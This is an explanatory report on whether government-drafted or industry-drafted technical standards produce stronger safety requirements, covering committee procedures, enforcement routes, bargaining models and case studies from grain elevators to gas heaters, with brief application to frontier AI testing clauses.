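# Government-drafted and industry-drafted technical standards: which produce stronger safety requirements, and what this means for frontier AI

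## Who writes technical standards, and what makes one strong?

A technical standard is a document that sets requirements, test methods or practices for a product, process or organisation. For example, one standard limits the gaps in a child's bunk bed, another describes how a laboratory should test a lithium battery, and a third lists the steps for identifying hazards on a food producer's farms. Legislators tend to state safety goals broadly, and standards turn those goals into specifications that an engineer can build to and an inspector can check.

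Government agencies write some technical standards, but industry writes many more, mostly through standards bodies, which are usually private organisations whose committees draft and revise standards. ASTM International and UL are among the best known in the United States. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI do similar work for Europe, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works worldwide. Regulators of aircraft, power grids and toys have argued for decades over who should write safety standards. The same question now arises for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

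*OMB Circular A-119* (2016), an instruction from the White House Office of Management and Budget to federal agencies, defines technical standards broadly. It includes specifications, test methods, definitions, labelling rules and management practices, but excludes professional codes of conduct and institutional codes of ethics. A procedure for testing an AI company's models could therefore count as a standard, but the company's published values would not.

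*Engineering Rules*, JoAnne Yates and Craig Murphy's history of technical standards, distinguishes standards for safety from those for performance and for interoperability, which means that parts from different makers fit together. A contributor to a symposium on the book, hosted by the law journal blog Notice & Comment, observed that almost everyone in a market cares more about having one uniform rule for such parts than about which rule it is. Safety is closer to zero-sum, since one party often pays for protection that another enjoys. Individual consumers, passengers and workers who use machines also seldom have a formal place in the standard-writing process. The contributor doubted that a process that worked so well for compatible parts would work as well for safety.

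### Inside a standards committee

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), develop standards under a shared rulebook (ISO/IEC, 2026). The voters are national standards bodies, not firms. A project begins as a proposal, which needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote. At least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must also supply experts, who write a working draft. The committee then circulates a fuller draft for at least eight weeks of comment and must respond to every comment.

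Once the chair judges that the members agree, the draft goes to all national bodies for a 12-week vote. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the text then needs technical changes, a revised version usually goes to a final six-week vote under the same thresholds. After that vote, nobody may change its technical content. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached this final stage within 36 months, though a committee can ask for one extension of up to a year.

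ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection meets that description. They must hear the objectors and try to satisfy them, but the objectors have no veto.

American committees work under rules from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards bodies. ANSI (2025) requires open participation, public comment, written answers to objections and a right of appeal. By its traditional test of balance, no single interest group, such as producers or users, should make up more than a third of a committee that writes safety standards. But ANSI can approve a different formula, a committee that fails the test must try to recruit more widely, and nobody checks for domination by one interest unless an affected party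 complains in writing. ASTM International's *Committee Balance and Voting Requirements* allows producers to hold up to half of the votes.

ASTM also gives dissenters unusual leverage. According to Morgan (2018), a single negative vote with written reasons stops an item until the committee has considered and resolved it, which the committee can do by finding the reasons unpersuasive. According to ASTM International's *Balloting and Handling Negative Votes* (2026), an item then needs two-thirds approval in the subcommittee and 90% in the main committee, with at least 60% of ballots returned at each level. Just over a tenth of main committee votes can therefore hold up a text. This leverage is available both to safety advocates who want stricter requirements and to manufacturers who want looser ones.

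Standards bodies generally review each published standard at least every five years, but the AI Standards Hub expects AI standards to need attention more often (*Standards at a glance*).

### The range of drafting routes

In the simplest arrangement, an agency writes the requirements itself. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) did this in 2000 with its rules to keep children from getting trapped in bunk beds. American officials call this kind of standard a government-unique standard.

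An agency may instead write only a first draft and hand it to a standards body, which settles the final text. The result is a government-seeded standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, is trying this method on AI with its "Zero Drafts". An agency can also bring in outside experts to do the writing. For example, NIST's director chairs a committee whose members draft the federal guidelines for voting machines, according to an agency's own account in the *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Reczek, 2025).

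The government is one participant among many on a balanced committee like those at ASTM or ISO. These committees write voluntary consensus standards, which bind no one until a law, contract or buyer requires them. An industry consortium gives industry even more control, since its member firms can write standards for themselves under whatever rules they choose.

A standard can move along this range over time, as Meidinger (2009) described in *Private Import Safety Regulation and Transnational New Governance*. After a run of food scares, large European retailers, led by British ones, formed a group to write a common standard for growing fruit and vegetables. Only retailers belonged for several years, until growers saw that the retailers would go ahead without them and joined as equal partners. A technical committee that included consumer and environmental organisations finished the standard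 in 2001. The retailers had begun by writing rules for their suppliers, which differs from an industry writing rules for itself, although both count as "private".

The organisation that publishes a standard may not be the only one that shaped it. CPSC staff worked on voluntary standards for 88 products or hazards in fiscal year 2024, according to the agency's account in Reczek. The Office of Management and Budget encourages federal staff to vote on standards committees as equal members. NIST's information technology laboratory runs its own consensus process under NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025), so a government body is organising the kind of procedure private bodies use.

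### Drafting, enforcing and checking

Writing a standard, making it binding and checking compliance are separate jobs that people often treat as one. UL's early history shows how different organizations can divide them. As Meidinger recounts, UL began testing arc lamps, fuses and heaters in the 1890s and was writing its own standards within a decade. Insurers funded its early growth and often required their customers to use products that UL had certified. UL wrote the standards and checked compliance, insurers enforced them, and no government needed to take part.

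Checking, which specialists call conformity assessment, ranges from a supplier's own declaration to testing by an independent laboratory. In private schemes, the firm that wants a certificate generally chooses and pays the inspector. Meidinger notes that the inspector must then please a client while protecting a reputation for integrity. A demanding standard that is checked leniently may well deliver less safety than a modest one that is checked strictly. Any comparison of government and industry drafting therefore has to separate the drafter's effect from the effects of enforcement and checking.

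In the United States, the most direct way to make a voluntary standard binding is incorporation by reference, in which an agency cites a private standard in a regulation and so gives it the force of law. The Consumer Product Safety Commission did this with UL's standard for products that contain button batteries. One drawback is that the standards body usually holds the copyright and may charge for copies, while federal law requires only that the text be "reasonably available" to the people it affects. Another is that the citation applies to a particular edition, so an improved version has no legal force until the agency updates its rule. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to review such citations every three to five years.

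The European Union uses a gentler method, the presumption of conformity. The European Commission asks a European standards body to write a "harmonised" standard that covers certain legal requirements. The Commission reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. A manufacturer may still prove compliance another way, but this usually involves more work and more legal risk. The EU's AI Act applies the same method to high-risk AI systems.

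Buyers can make a standard binding without regulation. Government purchasing, especially for defence, led to many American safety standards from about the Second World War onward. A supermarket chain that refuses uncertified vegetables has much the same power over a grower as an inspector who can impose fines. Insurers can also enforce a standard by refusing cover to those who don't meet it.

Liability for injuries works less directly. American courts treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof of it. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, which concerned tugboats without working radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. According to Notice & Comment, courts give voluntary standards no more weight than custom. By contrast, a firm that breaks a safety regulation without a good explanation has breached its duty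 of care, although a firm that follows the regulation can still be found liable. Incorporating a standard into regulation by reference therefore increases the legal risk of ignoring it but doesn't guarantee protection to firms that comply. In Britain, the Food Safety Act of 1990 made sellers strictly liable for harmful food but excused those who had taken all reasonable precautions. Meidinger identifies this defence as one reason British retailers worked so hard on private standards.

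### The American preference for private standards

Section 12(d) of the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires US federal agencies to carry out their policies using standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of drafting their own. An agency may depart from this if compliance would be illegal "or otherwise impractical", but its head must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget.

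The details in Circular A-119 leave agencies more room than the statute suggests. The Office of Management and Budget defines "impractical" to include any use of a private standard that would be inadequate, ineffectual or less useful than another standard. It also states that the policy does not limit an agency's power to decide how much risk is acceptable or how much protection to require. An agency can therefore adopt a private test method and set its own pass mark. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, the agency may write one, ask a standards body to write one, or use a consortium's standard.

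Agencies report using few of their own standards in place of private ones. Reczek counted 83 of these government-unique standards in use in fiscal year 2024, two of them new. The count is a poor measure of how many standards the government writes, because it excludes the Department of Defense and NASA, which report separately, and because agencies need not list a standard of their own if no similar private one exists.

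### What counts as strong

"Strong" can mean several things, and a standard may have one kind of strength without the others. Four parts are open to measurement:

- **Hazards covered.** A battery standard that deals with fire but not with swallowing has a gap, however strict it is about fire.
- **Level set.** This is the limit, score or margin that separates a pass from a fail.
- **Verifiability.** An outsider must be able to detect a failure.
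- **Bindingness.** Something must happen to a firm that ignores the text.

The text of a requirement determines its stringency, meaning which hazards it covers, how much protection it demands and how easily compliance can be verified. Its binding force comes mostly from outside the text, through a regulator, buyer, insurer or court. The Office of Management and Budget asks agencies to consider similar points when they evaluate a private standard, including the protection it offers, the clarity of its wording and their ability to enforce it.

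A requirement is durable if it survives challenges in court, in the legislature and in the committee that wrote it, and if it remains adequate as technology and knowledge change. The age of a text is a poor measure of its durability, because a rule can stay in force for decades after it has stopped protecting anyone, and a good standard may disappear because its committee has replaced it with a stricter one.

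Strength also depends on the kind of requirement. Prescriptive requirements specify the means, such as the material or dimensions of a guard rail. Performance-based requirements specify the result and let the firm choose the means. For example, no gap in the bed may admit a block the size of a child's torso. Management-based requirements specify a process the firm must run, such as searching its designs for places where a child could become stuck, fixing them and keeping records. US policy favours performance-based requirements where feasible, because they leave room for new designs. Meidinger found private schemes moving towards management-based requirements, which suit risks too varied or changeable for a fixed list.

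Management-based requirements are the hardest to judge from outside, because an auditor can confirm that a process exists without learning whether it works. But they can still be specific. The hazard-control method common in the food industry is management-based, and it requires producers to set critical limits at each control point, monitor readings, and act when a reading crosses a limit.

### The measures applied to two AI clauses

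Two invented clauses show how the measures work. One requires an AI developer to "assess dangerous capabilities" before releasing a model. The other requires the developer to run test X and not to release the model if it scores above Y, where a higher score indicates a more dangerous model.

| Measure | "Assess dangerous capabilities" | "Run test X and do not release above score Y" |
|---|---|---|
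| Hazards covered | Potentially all, but the developer chooses | Only those that test X detects |
| Level set | None; release may follow any result | Score Y |
| Verifiability | An inspector can confirm that an assessment took place, but hardly that it was good enough | An inspector can repeat the test and compare scores |
| Bindingness | Depends on the law or contract behind it | The same |
| Survival under challenge | Gives opponents little to attack | Gives opponents a test and a number to dispute |
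| Adequacy over time | Extends to new hazards without revision | Lapses when test X stops tracking the danger |

The clause with the test is stronger in most respects, because an outsider can prove that a developer has broken it. But its strength depends heavily on Y. A drafter who wants a weak rule can set Y far above any current model's score, and the clause will then forbid nothing, however precise it is. The instructions for test X also matter, because a tester who makes one half-hearted attempt to draw out a capability will record a lower score than one who spends a month on it.

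The open-ended clause has the advantage of still applying when a model acquires a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for. It would be stronger if a regulator could reject a poor assessment, though that strength would come more from the regulator's power and judgment than from the clause's wording.

### Why raw comparisons mislead

Comparing the average scores of government standards and industry standards would be almost useless, because agencies and industries choose different hazards to write standards for.

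The American rules create this bias. An agency is supposed to use a private standard if it finds it good enough, so the official list of government-unique standards contains only cases where officials decided the private text fell short. The CPSC's entries in Reczek are examples. The agency wrote its own bunk-bed rules to go beyond ASTM's protection against entrapment. It banned lead in candle wicks after judging a private standard technically unsound and unlikely to win compliance. For the labelling of button-battery packages, it examined fourteen existing texts and found that none met the requirements Congress had set. The government text was stronger in all three cases, but the list excludes cases where the agency found the private standard good enough.

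Selection effects can also make industry standards look stronger. According to *Technical Standards in Health and Safety Regulation* (2019), a chapter in a handbook on standards law, private standards are more rigorous than government rules in some industries and are the only safety norms available in others. Firms have good reason to write demanding standards for hazards that frighten customers or cost little to fix. An agency may be left with hazards that are expensive to control or that harm people who never bought the product. If it then sets a modest limit, its standard will look weak beside an industry standard for an easier problem.

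Government-drafted and industry-drafted standards are also not independent of each other. Meidinger lists the wish to forestall government regulation among the lasting motives for private standards, so the threat of regulation may explain some of the strictness of an industry standard. A fair comparison needs government and industry standards that address the same hazard, date from about the same time, and have similar enforcement.

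## Why might the author of a standard affect its strength?

An agency and an industry committee writing standards for the same hazard need consent from different people, start with different knowledge and face different consequences if they produce nothing. Each of these differences can make a standard stricter or looser.

### Consensus and the reluctant firm

A common argument against industry drafting is that competitors who must agree will settle for the "lowest common denominator", whatever the least willing of them can tolerate. In a simple model of this argument, five firms are writing a safety standard. Stringency is measured on a scale where 1 is the status quo, and each firm has a ceiling, the strictest standard it would accept in place of the status quo. The ceilings are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, and the committee adopts the strictest text that can win enough votes.

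If every firm must agree, the result is 2. If four of five votes are enough, the committee can overrule its most reluctant member and reach 3. A simple majority yields 5. ISO and ASTM set their thresholds between a simple majority and unanimity, so the argument applies to them less strongly. According to Lytton's *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (2014), the political scientist Ross Cheit disputed the argument altogether, having found that unreasonable private standards were more often too strict than too lax.

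A reluctant firm can also hold out. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, working paper 2009, published 2012) models two firms that each propose a technology and know the quality only of their own. They cannot compromise or pay each other, so the contest lasts until one gives way. Both profit from the winning proposal in proportion to its quality, but its sponsor takes the larger share. With shares of 60% and 40%, a firm would give way at once if it knew that its rival's proposal was more than 1.5 times as good as its own. The firm with the better proposal gains more from winning, so it holds out longer and its proposal wins. But the contest causes delay, which grows with the gap between the two shares. A neutral party can improve on this outcome by breaking the deadlock with a coin toss, and so can an agency that will decide for itself after a deadline.

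Farrell and Simcoe assume that both firms prefer either proposal to having no standard. That is reasonable for plugs and sockets, but a firm facing an expensive safety requirement may prefer no standard. Delay saves such a firm money, so its willingness to wait is not evidence that its proposal is good.

Commercial interests can slow a standards committee. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) studied records from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, for 1993 to 2003, when many companies were joining. To separate disagreement from routine delay, it compared standards with documents that went through the same publication process but needed no endorsement. Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation was associated with 7.8 more days of work on a standard. Participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which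 implies about eight extra months per standard. These were compatibility standards, so the figure is only a rough guide to safety committees.

Nobody from outside the industry votes in the five-firm model, and cost helps to keep consumers off real committees. Farrell and Simcoe cite an estimate that a medium-to-large company spends $50,000 a year on each standards body it joins. Giving consumers seats helps only if the voting rule lets their votes change the result. In the model, two consumer representatives who would accept anything up to 10 would raise the majority result from 5 to 6 but leave the unanimous result at 2.

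Firms can also avoid a standard they dislike, either by ignoring it if it is voluntary or by taking their proposals to a friendlier standards body. If the two firms that voted against a voluntary standard of 5 stay at 1 while the other three comply, the average level of protection is 3.4. Simcoe describes a model by Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole in which sponsors choose the most sympathetic body whose approval will still persuade users. Avoidance therefore does the most damage where buyers cannot tell a demanding body from a lenient one, or do not care.

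### Why firms may want strict standards

Several pressures can raise the firms' ceilings. One is knowledge, since engineers who work with a product know how it fails and what a remedy would cost. Lytton's history of American fire safety gives an example. Fires destroyed large parts of several cities in the late nineteenth century, but local governments lacked the expertise to respond, and developers and residents resisted higher building costs. The insurers who backed UL investigated the causes of fires, and cities later wrote UL's standards into their building codes. To keep its judgments impartial, UL charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed, and its results needed approval from councils whose members had no commercial interest in the products.

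The insurers paid for fires, while the manufacturers would have to pay to prevent them. UL's success is therefore better evidence for letting those who bear the losses write standards than for letting the firms that must comply write them. That success also depended on fire losses being insured and frequent enough to measure. An insurer has much less reason to demand precautions against harm to uninsured strangers, or against harm so rare that nobody can price it.

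Large buyers can exert similar pressure if sellers have nowhere else to sell. According to Meidinger, four supermarket chains controlled 70% of the British grocery market when they pushed for common farming standards. The chains sold much of their food under their own names, so a supplier's mistake directly damaged their reputations.

Liability is a less dependable influence. It gives firms a reason to show that they took care, but following a weak standard may be enough to do so. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a careless firm can join an industry code and, after an accident, cite its membership as proof of accepted practice. Liability strengthens the standard itself only if courts are willing to find an entire industry careless.

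A leading firm may also want a strict standard because it would raise competitors' costs more than its own. Suppose a new requirement adds $1 to the leader's cost per unit and $5 to everyone else's, and the market price rises by $3. The leader gains $2 on each unit it sells, while its rivals lose $2. In the five-firm model, the firm with a ceiling of 9 may be in this position. Economists call this strategy "raising rivals' costs". Lytton reports that some manufacturers have accused UL of setting high standards to favour particular companies.

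A firm that is ahead in implementing a proposed standard still needs others' votes, and its lead gives them a reason to vote against the standard. Farrell and Simcoe (2011) note in *Four Paths to Compatibility* that firms may try to block or delay a standard when a rival is well ahead in implementing it. The leading firm may also choose requirements that match its own patents or production methods, which can make the standard expensive to meet without making anyone much safer.

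### What helps and hinders an agency

Legislators can give an agency a duty to protect people who have no seat on a committee. The agency's staff do not depend on the regulated firms for their salaries, and its rules bind every firm, including those that would have voted no. Suppose that in the five-firm case an agency wants a standard of 8, but there is a probability *p* that courts strike the rule down and leave the status quo of 1. The expected stringency is then 8(1 − *p*) + *p*, which is 4.5 if *p* is 0.5 and 6.6 if *p* is 0.2. On average, the agency gets a stricter standard than a simple-majority committee only if *p* is below about 0.43, and a stricter one than a unanimous committee if *p* is below about 0.86.

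In the United States, a standards committee can set a safety threshold by professional judgment if it has the votes, whereas an agency must normally justify its threshold with evidence. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, for example, the Consumer Product Safety Commission must generally find that a rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk. If industry already has a voluntary standard, the commission must also find that the standard is inadequate or that too few firms are likely to comply. Courts can review whether the evidence supports these findings. These tests are hardest to pass for rare disasters and new technologies, because there are few injuries to count. But an agency with good injury data may find that a cost-benefit test helps it defend a strict rule.

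Some agencies never aim as high as 8. They may lack the staff to understand a technology, or they may come to serve the industry they regulate, which economists call capture. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, give the usual explanation for capture. Small groups organise more easily than large ones because each member has more at stake and less opportunity to leave the work to others. A rule might, for example, cost ten firms $1 million each and benefit a million consumers by $20 each. The benefits would be twice the costs, but every firm would have reason to hire a lobbyist and almost no consumer would. Capture is therefore most likely where a few firms bear the costs of a rule and the benefits are widely spread.

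Capture can also distort comparisons between public and private standards. In a model by de Bettignies and Robinson, firms sometimes profit by lobbying for poor rules and then being seen as good citizens for improving on them. A private standard may then look strong compared with a government rule that the same firms helped to weaken.

An agency may also have a second mission that conflicts with strong standards. The US National Security Agency, for example, both protects communications and intercepts them.

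### Bargaining under threat

The threat of an agency rule can change what a committee will accept. Suppose the agency may issue its rule of 8 if the five firms fail to pass a text. A firm that votes no will then get either 8 or the status quo. By definition, a firm finds its own ceiling and the status quo equally acceptable, so for the firm with a ceiling of 2, an even chance of 8 or the status quo is as bad as an even chance of 8 or 2. If each extra point of stringency costs the firm the same amount, that gamble is as bad as a certain 5, so the firm will vote for anything up to 5. In general, a firm with ceiling *c* will accept up to 8(1 − *p*) + *pc*, where *p* is the probability that the status quo remains if the vote fails.

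| Who decides | No threat | Threat, *p* = 0.5 | Threat, *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, unanimity | 2 | 5 | 6.8 |
| Committee, four votes of five | 3 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Committee, simple majority | 5 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Agency alone, on average | – | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Under threat of regulation, even an industry committee that must agree unanimously can set a standard slightly stronger than the agency's average, because every firm was already willing to go somewhat beyond the status quo, while an agency defeat in court would return them all to it.

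These figures show the most that the firms would accept, which may be more than they need to offer. If the agency would drop its plans in return for a standard of 4, the firms have no reason to pass anything stricter. Maxwell and colleagues (2000) modelled how much firms will offer. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to pay to organise and lobby for a law, and finally the firms compete in the market. The firms can prevent a law by offering just enough to keep consumers from organising. For example, if a law would be worth $10 million to consumers but would cost them $4 million to win, a voluntary cut worth slightly more than $6 million may satisfy them.

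The size of the offer therefore depends on how easily consumers can organise. If organising is too hard, they pose no threat and the firms do nothing. As it gets easier, the firms offer more. But if it becomes very easy, firms may find it more profitable to fight a law than to prevent one, and may abandon voluntary cuts. Maxwell and colleagues show that under some conditions a voluntary cut leaves both consumers and firms better off than a political fight would, partly because they avoid the cost of lobbying. The cut can still fall short of what would be best for society.

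To test the effect of the threat, they examined releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which they describe as unregulated at the time, across US states from 1987 to 1992. Total releases fell by 40% over that period. They measured the threat of regulation by membership in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, and allowed for the possibility that pollution itself affected membership. One additional member per thousand residents was associated with a level of releases, relative to the value of goods shipped, about 5% below average.

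This result moderately supports the theory. Conservation groups may be large in places where customers, employees and neighbours also press firms to pollute less, so the result does not isolate the effect of firms' fear of new laws. The statistical method also assumes that education and voting patterns affect pollution only through group membership, which is doubtful. Finally, the study measured how much pollution firms released, not what any written standard required.

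The five-firm model also leaves out a good deal. It reduces stringency to one number, so it cannot represent a standard that is strict about the wrong hazard. It fixes the agency's demand at 8, although an agency that fears the courts might ask for less, because a rule of 6 that was certain to survive would be worth more than a rule of 8 with an even chance of surviving. The model also omits delay and assumes that firms obey the standards they vote for. Maxwell and colleagues make a similar assumption, since firms in their model cannot go back on a voluntary cut.

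### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's experience gives reason to doubt the assumption that firms will comply. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government distrust or consider unsafe. The chemical industry clearly fit that description after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created its Responsible Care programme in 1989 and made participation a condition of membership.

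The programme contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. For instance, it required "ongoing reduction" of waste, and King and Lenox note that a company could meet this requirement by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

King and Lenox compared members with other chemical firms, using government data on toxic releases from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's releases with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry. Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and then improved more slowly. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the decade, and its progress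 sped up after 1990, but members improved no faster than before.

The evidence that membership did no good is stronger than the evidence that it helped, but it is not strong proof that membership did harm. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the negative effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. That check had little statistical power, because it relied on the few firms that joined or left after the programme began. Members may have reported their pollution more fully at the start. The study also did not measure accidents or worker safety, which the programme covered.

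King and Lenox attribute the disappointing result to the lack of penalties. They contrast the chemical industry's programme with the nuclear industry's safety association, which could pass its findings to a government regulator with the power to close a plant. By 2002 the chemical industry had added a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later reported in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that participants had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced their toxic waste. The industry was still writing its own code, so a change of author cannot explain the improvement.

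## What did the closest matched comparison of public and private standards find?

Agencies and private bodies rarely write separate safety standards for the same hazard, so fair comparisons are scarce. Cheit (1990), in *Setting Safety Standards*, found four American cases of both doing so: grain elevators, aircraft cabin fires, woodstoves and gas space heaters. Cheit used them to question the old maxim that government safety standards are too severe and private ones too lenient.

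### Why he used pairs, and how he judged them

Comparing a public and a private standard for the same stove avoids having to calculate the right level of safety, which nobody can do from first principles. It also holds constant the industry's profits, the available data and most of the interest groups. But such pairs are rare and may not be typical. For example, an agency that knows of a private standard might regulate only what the private body left out.

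Cheit wanted to see how good private standards could be, so he chose private bodies with strong reputations and ruled out trade associations. He had less choice among public agencies. Two of his four cases involved the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which he thought might be close to the worst example of government regulation. He added the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) because it had a better reputation. He conducted 72 interviews, mostly in 1984 and 1985, and watched one private committee revise its standard.

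The data were too poor for Cheit to do a proper cost-benefit analysis of each standard, so he asked whether it fell within a "zone of reasonableness". A standard qualified if there was credible evidence that its benefits were more than trivial and that its costs did not greatly exceed them. (The book's printed definition reverses costs and benefits, but the verdicts make the meaning clear.) By "too strict" Cheit therefore meant "not worth the cost", so a standard could demand a lot without being too strict.

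### Grain elevators

Grain dust explodes when a dense cloud meets a spark, usually inside the bucket conveyor that lifts the grain. The first blast is often small, but it shakes loose the dust on floors and rafters, which feeds larger blasts. A layer a hundredth of an inch thick is enough to spread the flame. Between 1976 and 1987, 273 explosions at American grain facilities killed 146 people. Operators can control the sparks or remove the dust, and the argument over standards was mostly about the dust.

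The private standard came from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a membership organisation whose volunteer committees write fire codes. The NFPA took up the subject after a series of explosions in 1919 and 1921. Insurers were the largest group on the committee, and a grain company's representative chaired it. The only requirement on dust in its standard, NFPA 61B, was that "dust shall be removed concurrently with operations". Committee members tended to laugh when pressed to explain what this meant. Most of the standard applied only to new elevators, although old ones were more dangerous.

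Cheit thought that fear of lawsuits explained the vagueness better than the members' own reason, which was that science could not tell them how much dust to allow. Yet the same committee required operators to clean grain driers every 168 hours, a number it chose because a week has 168 hours. Two organisations represented on the committee, Continental Grain and the insurer Factory Mutual, already used a dust limit of an eighth of an inch in their in-house standards. The two largest explosions of 1977 had led to settlements of about $25 million each, and lawyers brought up 61B in almost every such case.

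In the third week of December 1977, explosions at three grain elevators and two feed mills killed 59 people. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, had no grain standard of its own and issued citations based on 61B. It lost almost every appeal because the text was too vague or the relevant passage was in an advisory appendix.

OSHA then turned to the National Academy of Sciences, whose panel proposed that operators act whenever settled dust was deeper than a sixty-fourth of an inch. OSHA chose an eighth of an inch, which was eight times as lenient. The industry opposed both figures almost equally because it objected to any numerical limit that an inspector could check.

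The rule's estimated benefits and costs were close. Cheit put the annual benefits at $143 million to $286 million, while estimates of the annual cost ranged from $113 million (OSHA's) to $240 million (the industry's). The White House budget office delayed the rule until two more explosions led a senator to complain, and OSHA published it on the last day of 1987.

The final rule applied the eighth-inch limit to three priority areas of an elevator and exempted feed mills from it. An appeals court upheld the rest of the rule but sent the dust limit back to OSHA to reconsider whether the industry could afford it. The question was unresolved when Cheit's book went to press. Cheit judged OSHA's rule reasonable and 61B too lax.

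But 61B was strict about electrical equipment, which had to have passed tests in far dustier conditions than it would normally meet. According to Cheit, engineers decided the technical questions and tended to be strict, while the committee treated dust removal as a matter for management because it meant paying people to sweep.

### Aircraft cabin fires

In June 1983 a fire that started in the lavatory of an Air Canada jet killed 23 people. Three congressional committees held hearings within two months. The FAA issued a rule in March 1985, less than ten months after proposing it, so not every agency's rules take as long as the grain rule did. The FAA's rule required smoke detectors in lavatories, built-in extinguishers in lavatory waste bins, and more hand-held extinguishers. At least two on every plane had to contain Halon 1211, a chemical that interrupts combustion. FAA staff set the number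 of extinguishers by rule of thumb, adding roughly one for every hundred people on large aircraft.

NFPA had published a standard for aircraft extinguishers, NFPA 408, since 1956. The FAA officials who drafted the rule had not heard of it, although two of their colleagues sat on the NFPA committee responsible for it. By the late 1970s the standard was badly out of date. Its 1973 edition required three extinguishers on any aircraft with more than 61 passengers, even though jumbo jets were carrying over 300.

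NFPA's governing council pushed for a revision in 1980, and the new edition took effect in July 1984. It more than doubled the number of extinguishers, required one within thirty feet of every passenger, and prohibited carbon dioxide extinguishers, which the FAA still allowed. This made the private standard stricter than the FAA's on extinguishers, and nobody on the committee objected to the expense. But the standard was voluntary, and Cheit found no evidence that airlines or aircraft makers used it.

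Neither standard required extinguishers to have a flexible hose, which would have been a cheap improvement. One airline's tests suggested that a hose could make an extinguisher up to ten times as effective, since fires often start under seats or behind panels. NFPA only permitted hoses, partly because its standard relied on UL's general specification for extinguishers, which didn't require them. The FAA's staff conceded that hoses probably had "a lot of benefit" but did not want to change the rule so late.

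Cheit judged both standards too strict. The FAA had estimated benefits of $42.8 million and costs of $13.8 million, but it assumed two catastrophic cabin fires every ten years. One of the two fires behind that figure had occurred abroad on a foreign airline. The FAA also assumed that smoke detectors would prevent half of all lavatory disasters, but gave no basis for the number. Halving the expected number of fires would reduce the benefits to about $21 million, still more than the costs. If the equipment were also only half as effective as the FAA assumed, the benefits would fall to about $11 million, less than the costs.

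### Woodstoves

UL published its woodstove standard, UL 1482, in 1979, after certifying stoves for more than 25 years under an unpublished in-house standard. Its roughly sixty pages covered construction, stability, fire tests and labels. Cast iron had to be at least an eighth of an inch thick. During the fire tests, exposed walls near the stove could not become more than 117°F hotter than the surrounding air. Much of this was educated guesswork. To test glass doors, for instance, UL swung a two-inch steel ball at the glass from an angle that one of its engineers said "seemed about right".

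The government became involved after a retired chemist in Michigan who sold woodstoves wrote to several organisations in 1977 to complain that the labels on most stoves were inadequate. The Consumer Product Safety Commission took two years to accept his petition and about three more to write a rule. The rule covered only labels and instructions, including how far a stove should stand from a wall. Since the commission had no way of measuring a safe distance, it named UL's test as an appropriate method.

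While the commission deliberated, the share of new stoves certified to UL's standard rose from about 10% to about 80%. UL also rewrote its labels to meet most of the commission's concerns, so the federal rule could add little. By the commission's own figures, the rule had to reduce fires by 7% to cover its cost of $2.80 per stove. One staff member thought such information campaigns achieve an improvement of about 2% at most, and over 70% of stoves already carried similar labels. A 2% improvement among the remaining 30% would reduce fires by only 0.6%.

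Compliance with the mandatory rule turned out to be 70% or less, lower than compliance with the voluntary standard. The commission had trouble reaching small manufacturers and had written vague requirements, such as that labels be "legible". UL checked more closely, with inspectors visiting certified factories about four times a year, and building codes and insurers increasingly demanded its certification.

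Cheit judged UL 1482 reasonable and the federal rule too strict, but his main criticism was that neither limited how much creosote a stove could produce. Creosote, a flammable tar that builds up in chimneys, caused around 60% of woodstove fires. UL assured objectors that research would eventually make a test possible. One of its engineers told Cheit that UL would develop one if the industry asked for it and paid. The commission's staff avoided the subject because a technical standard would be hard to write and to defend in court.

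### Gas space heaters

An unvented gas heater releases its fumes into the room and can poison people with carbon monoxide if there isn't enough fresh air. A committee made up mainly of gas utilities and appliance manufacturers wrote the private standard, Z21.11.2. The laboratories of the American Gas Association, the utilities' trade association, ran the committee and certified the heaters. Between 1960 and 1980 the committee added requirements for automatic ignition, better shielding and cooler surfaces, which raised the price of a heater from about $50 to about $180.

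The committee was much less willing to require an inexpensive oxygen depletion sensor, which turns the heater off when oxygen runs low. European heaters had used the device since 1961, but the American laboratories treated it as optional. Manufacturers worried that if a sensor failed, a court would blame them for a death it would otherwise have blamed on the user.

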